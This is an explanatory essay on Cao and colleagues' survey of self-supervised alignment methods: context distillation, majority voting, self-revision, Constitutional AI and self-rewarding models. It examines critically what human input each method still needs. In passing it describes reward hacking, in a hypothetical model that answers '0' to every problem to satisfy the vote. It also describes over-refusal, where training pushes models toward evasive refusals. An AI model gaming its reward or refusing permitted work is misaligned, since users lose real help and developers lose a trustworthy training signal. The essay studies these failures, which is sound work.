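# Alignment through inductive bias in Boxi Cao and colleagues' survey: self-consistency, self-critique, decomposition and self-play

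## What does the survey mean by aligning a model through inductive bias?

Aligning a large language model means training it to behave as people intend. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but does not make it reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. It learns to do these things through further training, which requires an alignment signal, meaning something that marks one output as better than another.

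Traditionally, people have supplied the training signal in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, annotators write good responses to prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them. In preference training, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers can train a separate reward model on many of these preference pairs to predict which responses people will like, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It trains the language model directly to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

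All of this takes a great deal of human labour. A worse difficulty lies ahead, because annotators cannot reliably pick the better of two outputs when both are beyond their understanding. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge directly. In *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024) reviewed ways of getting an alignment signal with minimal human intervention, which they call automated alignment. One hard case they give is a request to peer-review their own survey, for which a human label for a single answer could take months to collect.

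The survey has thirteen authors, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology company Alibaba. They posted it in June 2024 and last revised it that September. Boxi Cao, Keming Lu and Xinyu Lu share first authorship, so the survey's views are the group's. Cao was then a doctoral candidate at the Academy's Institute of Software. He works on how language models acquire and retain factual knowledge, and on alignment and evaluation.

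Cao and colleagues sort the methods by where the signal comes from:

- **Behaviour imitation:** the target model copies the responses or preferences of another model, usually a stronger one.
- **Model feedback:** a reward model or a verifier grades the target's outputs.
- **Environment feedback:** the signal comes from the model's surroundings, such as a compiler that runs its code, a simulated society, or principles gathered from the public.
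- **Inductive bias:** the signal comes from the model's own outputs, together with an assumption about them.

The survey's categories overlap. Constitutional AI, in which a model revises and ranks responses against written principles, appears under inductive bias, model feedback and environment feedback, the last because people wrote the principles. A method can rely entirely on a model's own judgments and still use standards set by people.

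### From an assumption to a label

Inductive bias is an old machine learning term for the assumptions that any learner needs to generalize beyond its data. No finite set of examples determines what comes next. Given 2, 4, 6, a program might predict 8, but the formula 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3) also fits all three numbers and gives 14 for the fourth. To prefer 8, the program needs an assumption that isn't in the data, such as a preference for simple rules.

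The survey extends the term "inductive bias" to cover assumptions about the language model's own behaviour that let some of its outputs serve as labels. Suppose a model answers the same arithmetic problem ten times, without access to the correct answer, and gets 42 seven times. If we assume that the answer a model gives most often is usually right, we can use 42 as the label for training. When the assumption fails, training reinforces the model's mistakes.

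Cao and colleagues see two advantages in this approach. It saves the cost of supervision from outside the model, and it may let the model surpass its supervisor, which is difficult for a model trained by imitation because it tends to stop near its teacher's level. They cite AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself. Go is a somewhat favorable example, because its rules determine who has won, while most requests to a language model have no comparable rule for judging the answer.

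When there is no better model to supply better outputs, the survey's general rule is to get them through extra computation at answering time and use them to align the model. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* that, with total computation held equal, a fixed small model that used more computation on each question could outperform a model 14 times its size on problems where the small model already had some success. That condition probably limits the whole approach, because a model that never gets a kind of problem right has no better outputs to find.

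Extra computation alone doesn't change the model, so a training step has to follow. *AUTOALIGN* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a software toolkit from Cao's laboratory that includes both steps, calling them "policy improvement" and "iterative training". Policy improvement gets better outputs than usual from the current model, which can sample many answers and keep the best, write a chain of thought (reasoning set down before the final answer), or read a helpful instruction first. Iterative training then trains the model toward those outputs, so that it produces directly what used to take extra computation. The cycle can start again from the improved model.

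In training, developers can fine-tune on the better outputs alone or pair them with worse ones and apply DPO. The choice matters more when quality comes in degrees, as with summaries, than when an output is simply right or wrong, as with code judged by tests. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that models trained on ranked responses were much better at telling better responses from worse ones on the first kind of task than models that only imitated good responses, but had little advantage on the second.

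The survey groups the methods under five assumptions, each of which yields a substitute for the human label.

| Assumption | What takes the place of a human label |
|---|---|
| A model's uncertainty indicates how helpful its answer is | The answer the model gives most often or most confidently |
| Models can judge, critique and refine | The model's own grade, criticism or revision |
| Models learn from context | The answer the model gives with instructions or examples in view |
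| Tasks can be decomposed | An answer assembled from the answers to smaller tasks |
| Self-play improves models | The result of a contest between copies or roles |

The assumptions depend on one another. Cao and colleagues point out that a model's judgments are only as good as its calibration, or how well its confidence matches how often it is right, so self-judging can work only if the model's uncertainty carries information.

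### What counts as an improvement

In a footnote to the chapter, Cao and colleagues equate alignment with post-training, meaning the training that follows pretraining, and with helpfulness, rather than with steering the model's conduct. This changes how one should read the rest of the chapter, because under this definition a gain in arithmetic is a gain in alignment. A model that gives the right total more often is more helpful to someone who asks for a sum.

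Many readers will take "alignment" to mean more than this. Askell and colleagues define an aligned system as helpful, honest and harmless. A better arithmetic score bears directly on helpfulness, at most indirectly on honesty, and hardly at all on harmlessness, because a model could improve at arithmetic and remain just as likely to help with a fraud. The footnote's scope is legitimate for a survey of training methods, but it means that "this method aligns models" can be true in the survey's sense whether or not the method makes them safer.

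Two questions therefore apply to every method: whether it improved accuracy, helpfulness to users, or safety, and what human input remained. Answering the second often takes some work. People may have written the starting examples, principles or prompts. They may also have supplied an answer key used to pick the best version of the model, or the data that taught it to follow instructions before any self-improvement began.

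### Learning from context

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from its prompt, with no change to its parameters. A model shown three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, will usually continue with the French. Cao and colleagues treat this as a kind of learning in its own right, citing studies that find parallels with gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts parameters during training. A few sample conversations at the top of a prompt are enough to make a pretrained model act somewhat like an assistant. However, the effect disappears when the prompt is removed, and a long prompt takes computation on every query and can interfere with queries unrelated to it.

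Context distillation removes the need for the prompt by training the model to behave without it as it did with it. Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the technique. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. Simply fine-tuning on those conversations would have taught the model something different, which they illustrate with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list does not start out expecting 64; it has learned that text tends to look like such lists. To keep the effect of reading the prompt, they minimized

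$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here C is the prompt, X is text from a large corpus, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model being trained. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they match. Training therefore pushes the model to give each next word, without the prompt, the probability that the original model gave it with the prompt.

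Training the prompt into the model worked nearly as well as supplying it directly. Both methods reduced toxic text on 1,000 openings from a standard toxicity test, as measured by an automated detector, and the reductions were similar in the larger models. Paid raters who conversed with the models preferred the one with the actual prompt about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that training the prompt in made the model slightly worse. So 4,600 words of human writing, with no labels, improved safety by one imperfect measure. Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to align a model fully. For instance, a model that imitates an honest-seeming assistant may imply that it can book a flight when it cannot.

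The same procedure can teach a model a skill. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, had a model solve addition problems of up to eight digits on a "scratch-pad", with its working written out. They then discarded the working and trained the model to give the teacher's final answer directly. Accuracy on direct eight-digit addition rose from 0% to 95%, against 93% for the teacher with its scratch-pad. Training on the same data without distillation, first on the worked solutions and then on bare answers, reached 72%. The student was also faster, since it used an eighth of the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The outside input was 500 worked sums, from which the teacher had learned the scratch-pad method.

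Developers adopted the technique for practical reasons. Cao and colleagues report that Meta used it in Llama 2 to keep a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) in force over long conversations, and in Llama 3 to make the model's code more readable and better documented. For the Dromedary model, researchers used 16 hand-written rules to draw good responses from a pretrained model, then trained it on those responses. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) explains that the technique is attractive because it lets a developer add knowledge or behaviour without the costly data gathering that supervised fine-tuning requires.

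Recent versions train the student on responses it wrote itself. Older versions used the teacher's responses, so the student wasn't trained to recover from its own errors. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) have the student write a response without the context. The teacher, which sees the context, then assigns probabilities to each token of that response, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. With a system prompt for medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 68.4% to 72.2%. After the prompt was distilled into the model, it scored 76.7%, higher than the prompted model it had learned from.

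Ye and colleagues also report a "safety" result that shows why the first of the two questions matters. A smaller Llama model's score rose from 30.7% to 83.1%, but the task was to classify posts and sentences from datasets of hateful and offensive language. The result shows that the model got better at detecting such language, without testing whether the model itself behaved safely.

Their mathematics experiment comes closest to the survey's ideal. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, solved problems without an answer key and wrote down general lessons from its solutions. Its accuracy on new problems was 75.0% without the lessons, 77.6% with them in the prompt and 79.7% after distillation. When the researchers used 1,000 problems with known answers to choose the most useful set of lessons, accuracy after distillation rose to 80.9%. In this experiment, the known answers added about one percentage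 point to a gain of nearly five.

Context can also produce preference pairs without a person ranking the responses. Lu and colleagues gave a pretrained Qwen2-7B model the same request under two system messages, one asking for an intuitive, user-friendly response and the other for a confusing one, and trained it by DPO to prefer the first. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that a language model grades out of ten, rose from 5.03 to 7.29. The same model scored 7.34 after training on dialogues from a stronger teacher, and its developer's fully post-trained version scored 8.15. However, Lu and colleagues attribute the starting model's ability to instructions that its developer had mixed into the last phase of pretraining, so some of the alignment was there before the experiment began.

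None of these procedures checks whether the model was right when it had the context. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands how models learn in context, and that distillation may amplify any biases and errors in the process. One remedy is to put better information into the context, which can mean involving experts again. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) applies context distillation to a reward model. The reward model writes its own assessment of a response with an expert grader's comments in its context, then learns to produce such assessments without them. This closed about 80% of the performance gap the experiment targeted. Written comments alone worked as well as comments with scores and full deliberations, which matters if the expert is a person with limited time.

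## How well do voting and self-revision work when nobody supplies the right answer?

Without an answer key or an expert, the cheapest check on an answer is to ask the model again and see whether it agrees with itself. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned that check into a procedure:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes a chain of thought before its answer.
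2. Sample many chains of thought for the same question, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Set the reasoning aside, count the final answers and return the most common one.

If the m samples end in the answers a₁ to aₘ, the chosen answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

where the term inside the sum is 1 when a sample's answer matches a and 0 when it doesn't. The method rests on a guess about mistakes, namely that different sound arguments end in the same place while faulty ones scatter.

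Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. With five independent samples, the vote is right when at least three of them are, which has probability

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68$$

If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives about 32%. With 41 samples instead of five, the two figures become roughly 90% and 10%. So voting helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong, and a test divided evenly between the two would show no gain. Voting can work at lower accuracy when a question has many possible answers, since a right answer the model gives 40% of the time still wins if it gives no wrong answer more than, say, 20% of the time.

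The original accuracy gains from voting were large for 2022. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% with a single chain of thought and 74.4% with a vote over 40 chains. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, voting added only 1.7 points. In 2023, GPT-4 surpassed both GSM8K scores without voting, solving 95.5% of a sample of the problems. People had written the eight worked examples in the mathematics prompt. The method also needs answers that a program can match, so it can't take a straightforward vote among five essays.

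### What the vote depends on

Cao and colleagues treat the vote as a measure of the model's uncertainty, so it depends on the model's calibration. How confidence is measured also matters. When Wang and colleagues weighted each answer by the probability PaLM gave to the whole solution, adjusted for length, accuracy was 74.1%, against 74.4% for a plain count. PaLM gave its right and wrong solutions about the same probability, but the number of solutions that agreed still helped identify the right answer.

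Cao and colleagues warn that alignment training can damage calibration, which several studies had found to be good in pretrained models. They suggest three possible reasons. A model trained to avoid wrong answers learns to refuse where it used to give low-confidence answers. A model trained on a response format becomes more confident about the format, and some of that confidence may carry over to the answer. Further training on correct answers can also make the model overconfident. Self-training probably makes calibration worse, because the model trains on outputs it already considered likely. Its samples grow more alike, and a vote among nearly identical answers provides little information. Cao and colleagues suggest sampling with more randomness or filtering the labels the model generated before training on them.

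### From votes to training data

Jiaxin Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, used majority votes to train PaLM-540B. They took questions from the training sets of several reasoning benchmarks, without the answers, and sampled 32 chains of thought per question. They then fine-tuned the model on every chain that ended in the majority answer. In one of their examples, the question is how much a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees cost with a 20% tip. Two of the three chains shown reach $108, and the third reaches $96 because it leaves out the appetizer. The first two become training data without any check that $108 is correct.

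On GSM8K, training raised accuracy with a single chain of thought from 56.5% to 73.5%, nearly the 74.4% that voting had achieved before training. Accuracy with voting rose to 82.1%. Across six benchmarks, the gains with voting ranged from 1.1 to 7.7 percentage points. Wrong majorities did limited harm because they tended to be narrow. On the GSM8K training questions, larger majorities were right more often.

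People had still written the questions and the worked examples. When Jiaxin Huang and colleagues gave the model only ten real GSM8K questions and had it generate the rest, single-chain accuracy reached 66.2%, about seven points lower than with the human-written questions. After training, voting worked best at a sampling temperature (the setting for randomness) of 1.2, up from 0.7. They attribute this to a less varied output distribution, which is a sign of the narrowing that the survey warns about. They found the better setting by comparing accuracy on benchmarks, so this step relied slightly on known answers.

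### From votes to rewards

Reinforcement learning repeats the procedure continuously. The model samples a group of answers to a question. Samples that match the most common answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Training raises the probability of the rewarded samples, and the next vote uses samples from the updated model. Because this needs no answer key, a developer can run it on the test questions themselves, a variant called test-time reinforcement learning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a run in which this variant raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

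The weakness of this reward is that it measures agreement, and a model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme hypothetical case of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem, which would satisfy the vote every time. This would be reward hacking, where the reward rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure.

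In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several small models on majority-vote answers to 1,024 problems. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining, made lasting gains. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged toward a single output.

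Llama-3.2-3B initially failed to learn from majority votes, but it did learn from them after Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned it on worked reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems, keeping only reasoning that reached the correct answer. More pretraining on mathematical text increased the gain. They had also used known answers to choose the training problems, dropping any that a model solved in all of 16 attempts or in none. The reward in these experiments therefore used no labels, but much of the preparation did.

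### Why wrong votes can still help, and when they lock in

The success of training on votes is somewhat puzzling. A vote can only return the answer a model already favours, so training on a wrong majority ought to make the model worse. In October 2026, Wilson and colleagues proposed an explanation based on how training combines questions.

Each update adds up the gradients, or proposed parameter changes, from a whole batch of questions. In batches of 64 to 128, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. One wrong label therefore has little effect even on its own question. It does damage only if many wrong labels push the parameters the same way. For B gradients of typical length s,

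$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2 = B s^2\big(1 + (B-1)\bar{\rho}\big)$$

where ρ̄ is the average alignment between pairs of gradients. When ρ̄ is zero, the gradients mostly cancel and their sum grows only as the square root of B. For 256 questions, it is 16 times the length of a single gradient. With the alignment that Wilson and colleagues measured under true labels on questions with a correct majority, about 0.022, it would be about 41 times. The errors from majority voting had almost no alignment, so the useful part of the update outgrew them.

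To test this, they corrupted correct labels in two ways and measured the cosine between each resulting update and the true one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The kind of mistake mattered much more than the number of mistakes. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1, but flipping the same share by a rule based on response length lowered it to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31%, the update pointed slightly the wrong way. Majority voting had a cosine of 0.997.

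Even so, true labels worked better than votes when Wilson and colleagues trained a model. After 20 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points when trained on votes and 26.2 points when trained on true labels. Its accuracy when taking a vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes, and to 84.5% after training on true labels. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer it would have reached by voting. The runs were short and used one model, from a family that other researchers have found to improve even when trained on rewards unrelated to correctness. Wilson and colleagues also expect the cancellation to fail where errors have a common source, such as a widespread misconception, or where training repeats the same questions many times.

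In *The Race Is Decided Early!* (November 2026), Hwang, Park and colleagues studied how repeated training affects the answer to a single question. They used 500 multiple-choice questions with ten options each and trained until one letter reached a probability of 95%. They continued some runs for 300 steps, and none of the 1,792 questions already decided in those runs changed its answer.

Chance can decide the outcome only near the start. If two answers begin almost level, the first few sampled groups can put either one ahead, and the reward then widens the lead. In the simplest version of Hwang and colleagues' model, the runner-up wins with the probability that a normally distributed noise term exceeds the initial gap. In a real network, updates to the other eight answers also shift the gap, and they had to include this effect to predict the winners well. For one of the three models they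 tested, the favourite was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions, so accuracy depended a good deal on which answer took the lead early.

Their result is compatible with the October one, because training on a batch of varied questions can improve a model on average even if it settles permanently on wrong answers to some of them. Hwang and colleagues also found that questions influence one another. When 64 questions shared the same parameters, the initially favoured answer won 68% of the time, compared with 83% without sharing. A developer with few human labels could use them on the questions whose outcomes are still open, since these can be estimated before training. The experiments covered only single-letter answers, so we don't yet know how well the predictions hold for long chains of thought.

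### Asking the model to revise

Self-revision does not need answers that a program can count, so it applies to essays and code as well as sums. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model as writer, critic and editor. The model writes a first draft y₀ in response to a request x. It then comments on the draft and rewrites it in light of the comments:

$$f_t = M(p_{\text{fb}}, x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}}, x, y_0, f_0, \ldots, y_t, f_t)$$

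Here M is the model, f is its feedback, and the two p's are prompts containing human-chosen examples of useful feedback and good revisions. The procedure runs for at most four rounds and does not train the model. In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, gives the feedback that this is slow, and replaces the program's loop with the formula n(n+1)/2.

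Madaan and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 points. GPT-4's scores were as follows.

| Task | First output | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Solving mathematics problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |
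| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Using all of 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |

The average combines different kinds of measurement. The dialogue figures are the shares of head-to-head comparisons each version won, so a gain of 49 points means judges preferred the revised reply about three times in four. The mathematics figures are percentages of problems solved, and the three models gained between 0 and 0.2 points. The gains are mostly in helpfulness, as people or GPT-4 judged it.

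Madaan and colleagues traced the mathematics result to the feedback step. ChatGPT commented that everything looked good on 94% of the solutions. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points. The models could often revise a wrong solution once told it was wrong, but they could not find the errors themselves.

### Repairs and breakages

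In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test of revision without outside help. They had each model answer a question, review its answer and then answer again, without using the known correct answer (an oracle label) to guide or stop the corrections. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA, it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, because the request to find problems pushed it toward other plausible options. The size of the loss depended on how the request was worded. GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point on GSM8K with the gentlest of three prompts, but no prompt produced a gain.

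Revision raises accuracy only when it repairs more answers than it breaks. Take 100 answers, 75 right and 25 wrong. If the model repairs 5 of the wrong ones and breaks 6 of the right ones, 74 are right at the end. In this example it repaired 20% of its wrong answers and broke only 8% of its right ones, and it still lost ground, because it had three times as many right answers to break. In general, if a is the initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers repaired and b the share of right answers broken, revision helps only when

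$$(1-a)\,r > a\,b$$

The condition gets harder to meet as models improve. At GPT-4's 95.5% accuracy, the repair rate has to be more than 21 times the breakage rate. The condition applies to any model, but the measured rates come from 2023 models and may not match those of current ones. A newer model that reliably recognizes its right answers would leave them alone and could become more accurate by revising.

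Jie Huang and colleagues found that earlier studies reporting large gains from self-correction had used oracle labels, the correct answers, to stop revision as soon as the model got an answer right. Under that rule, the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one, so accuracy cannot fall. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with this rule. On a multiple-choice test, even guessing at random among the remaining options would raise accuracy. Cao and colleagues mention this criticism in their survey, but they cite Jiaxin Huang's paper on self-improvement instead of Jie Huang's.

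Another apparent gain from self-correction came from an unclear first prompt. In the Self-Refine task that asks for text using 20 to 30 given concepts, the original prompt did not clearly state that the model had to use all of them, and the feedback step supplied that instruction. When Jie Huang and colleagues put the instruction into the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts at its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

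Jie Huang and colleagues also compared self-correction with voting, using the same number of responses for each. They tested multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own, with no separate judge to pick a winner. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.2% after one round of debate, which took six responses, and 83.0% after two rounds, which took nine. A plain vote scored 85.3% with six responses and 88.2% with nine. Huang and colleagues concluded that this kind of debate is better understood as a way of reaching consensus, with the models doing the tallying, than as correction.

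## Can a model's judgment of its own answers replace human preference labels?

Models asked to review their own reasoning often missed their mistakes. They may catch harmful advice more easily, because a model that readily gives such advice can often explain what is wrong with it when asked. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this ability to train an assistant at Anthropic without human labels marking outputs as harmful. Instead, they wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution.

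They began with an assistant they had trained only on human judgments of helpfulness, so it tended to go along with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. They then prompt the same model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its response, and it writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When they prompt it to rewrite the response without the harmful content, the model advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.

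The model critiqued and revised each response four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the requests and revised responses, but not the critiques. They mixed in the first assistant's answers to ordinary requests to keep the new model helpful.

The second stage replaces the human who compares two responses. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a request like the one about the wifi. Another language model, the feedback model, reads both answers with a principle, such as one favouring what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and chooses A or B. The training label is the feedback model's relative confidence:

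$$t_A = \frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

If the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label is a 75% preference for A. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. They trained a preference model (a reward model that learns from comparisons) on the labels and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

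Only one kind of human label disappeared in the process.

| Training input | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness | The feedback model |
| 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness | People |
| 16 principles for each stage | The researchers |
| Requests meant to provoke harmful answers | People wrote 42,496, and a model generated 140,335 more |
| Ordinary requests for the first stage | People wrote all 135,296 |

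The researchers also put worked examples of critiques, revisions and comparisons into the prompts.

To measure harmlessness and helpfulness, Bai and colleagues had paid raters converse with pairs of models and choose the better response at each turn. They converted the choices into scores using Elo, the rating system used in chess. By these scores, the model after the first stage was more harmless than the helpful-only assistant but less harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and less helpful than either. After the second stage, it was significantly more harmless than both, without losing much helpfulness.

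The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels, however. The earlier labelers had tended to reward evasive answers, such as a flat refusal to discuss a topic. For the new test, Bai and colleagues told raters to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an equally harmless one that avoided the question. The principles suited this new standard better than the old labels, which did not fit it. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have done better, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a model judges harm as well as people do.

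The written critiques may also matter less than the method's description suggests. Bai and colleagues found that they were often inaccurate or overstated. For example, when the model reviewed an answer to a question about shoplifting, its fourth critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although the conversation hadn't mentioned children. Still, the first revision usually removed most of the harm, and large models that revised their answers without a critique scored almost as well on harmlessness. Most of the improvement probably came from the instruction to remove harmful content, which the model could already follow.

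### A model that grades its own helpfulness

Constitutional AI left helpfulness to human judges. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model judge that as well. They used LLM-as-a-judge, which means prompting a language model to score or compare responses, and made the judge the same model that was being trained. Their starting point was Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of grading. Each round then went as follows:

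1. A separate model generates new requests in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The model in training writes four responses to each request.
3. It grades each response out of five, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times and averages the grades.
4. The highest-graded and lowest-graded responses form a preference pair, unless their grades are equal.
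5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the updated model begins the next round.

Yuan and colleagues tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate was 9.94% before any self-rewarding, 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. The average answer also grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552. Language-model judges tend to favour longer answers, so some of the gain may come from length alone, as Yuan and colleagues note. In a blind test on 50 requests, the researchers' own preferences followed the same trend, but people can favour longer answers too.

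The gains were mostly in general helpfulness. On MT-Bench, the score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 out of ten over the two rounds, while the score for writing, humanities and similar categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge. They left safety testing to future work.

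The training still relied on outside help in two less visible ways. Llama 2-Chat, which its developer had trained on more than a million human annotations, wrote the new requests. Anthropic's Claude 2 compared versions of the model during training to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues report in an appendix that the model in training can write the requests itself, so the reliance on Llama 2-Chat may be avoidable.

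### Where the judging skill came from

The experiment also suggests that the model's judgment improved more from human rankings than from self-training. Yuan and colleagues measured how often the model ranked two responses in the same order as people had. Agreement was 65.1% after training on only the 3,200 example answers. Adding the 1,630 grading examples raised it by 13.6 points, to 78.7%. The model had written the grades and justifications in those examples, but the researchers kept only the ones whose order matched human rankings. Two rounds of self-rewarding then raised agreement by another 3 points, to 81.7%.

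The wording of the judging prompt mattered more than either. The model that had scored 65.1% agreed with people only 26.6% of the time when given another five-point prompt, which described levels of quality instead of adding up points. That is worse than a coin toss, perhaps because many responses received equal grades. Someone had to compare the grades with human rankings to find out that the first prompt was better.

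To see what this accuracy is worth in training, suppose a model writes a good answer with probability q, and we sample two. When one is good and the other bad, the judge picks the good one with probability p. The chosen answer is good with probability

$$q^2 + 2q(1-q)p = q + q(1-q)(2p-1)$$

The second term is the gain from judging, which is zero if the judge is guessing (p = 0.5) or the model never writes a good answer (q = 0). If half the answers are good and we take the agreement rates above as p, selection adds about 7.6 percentage points with the 65.1% judge, 14.4 with the 78.7% judge and 15.9 with the 81.7% judge. In this simplified case, human rankings nearly double the gain, and self-training adds another 1.5 points.

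### Reproductions from the survey's laboratory

Lu and colleagues used their AutoAlign toolkit to try both methods on smaller open models. They ran a version of Constitutional AI that used DPO in place of the preference model and reinforcement learning. To reduce position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, they had the model compare each pair of answers in both orders and discarded ties.

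On SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, Mistral v0.1's score rose from 0.54 to 0.75 after fine-tuning on revisions and to 0.86 after DPO. Mistral v0.2's score rose from 0.81 to 0.91 and then 0.92. Most of the improvement came before the model compared any responses. The fine-tuning data also contained 2.5 helpful examples for every revised one. Lu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the helpful examples alone, so some of the gain may come from ordinary instruction training. They also did not report how helpful these models were, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models became more discerning or just refused more.

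Self-rewarding helped much less in their experiments. Fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written dialogues raised Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score from 1.86 to 5.46. Training on human-rated examples raised it to 5.48, and two rounds of self-rewarding to 5.58. The model's judging also improved mostly before self-rewarding began. The share of cases in which it reproduced the full human ranking rose from 5.1% to 28.4% with the human-rated examples, then was 29.2% after the first self-rewarding round and 27.9% after the second.

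This is weak evidence against the method, because the two experiments differed in more than model size. Lu and colleagues used a DPO learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ in the first round, about an eighteenth of Yuan and colleagues' starting rate. Such small steps may have barely changed the model. The result does show that following the recipe doesn't guarantee the original gains.

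The laboratory's most successful result on helpfulness came from the experiment with contrasting system prompts, which needed no judge because the prompt that produced a response also determined its label. However, the near-tie with training on a stronger teacher's dialogues may depend on details of the training or the scoring. Lu and colleagues report MT-Bench scores of 7.34 for the teacher-trained model in that comparison and 5.93 in another set of results, and do not explain the difference.

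### Can a model recognize quality that it does not produce?

Judging its own answers can only help a model if it is better at telling good answers from bad than at producing good ones. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap, and Cao and colleagues describe a dispute about whether it is real. Some researchers hold that models have knowledge they can use to criticize an answer but not to write one. Others hold that models gain the ability to give feedback as they learn to follow instructions. Sceptics regard the apparent skill as an illusion that depends on particular data and reflects biases. They point out that a model can learn to imitate expert writing without the understanding needed to criticize it.

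The evidence differs by task. In mathematics, models could often fix a wrong solution once told it was wrong but rarely noticed the error unaided, which is nearly the opposite of what self-judgment requires. With harmful requests, the gap between judging and answering was real, but it arose because earlier training had rewarded only helpfulness. The assistant in the wifi example could already write a harmless answer, and did so as soon as a prompt asked for one. In that setting, self-judgment changes which of its existing abilities a model uses by default. That is valuable for safety, but far from the supervision of work no person could judge that Cao and colleagues hope for.

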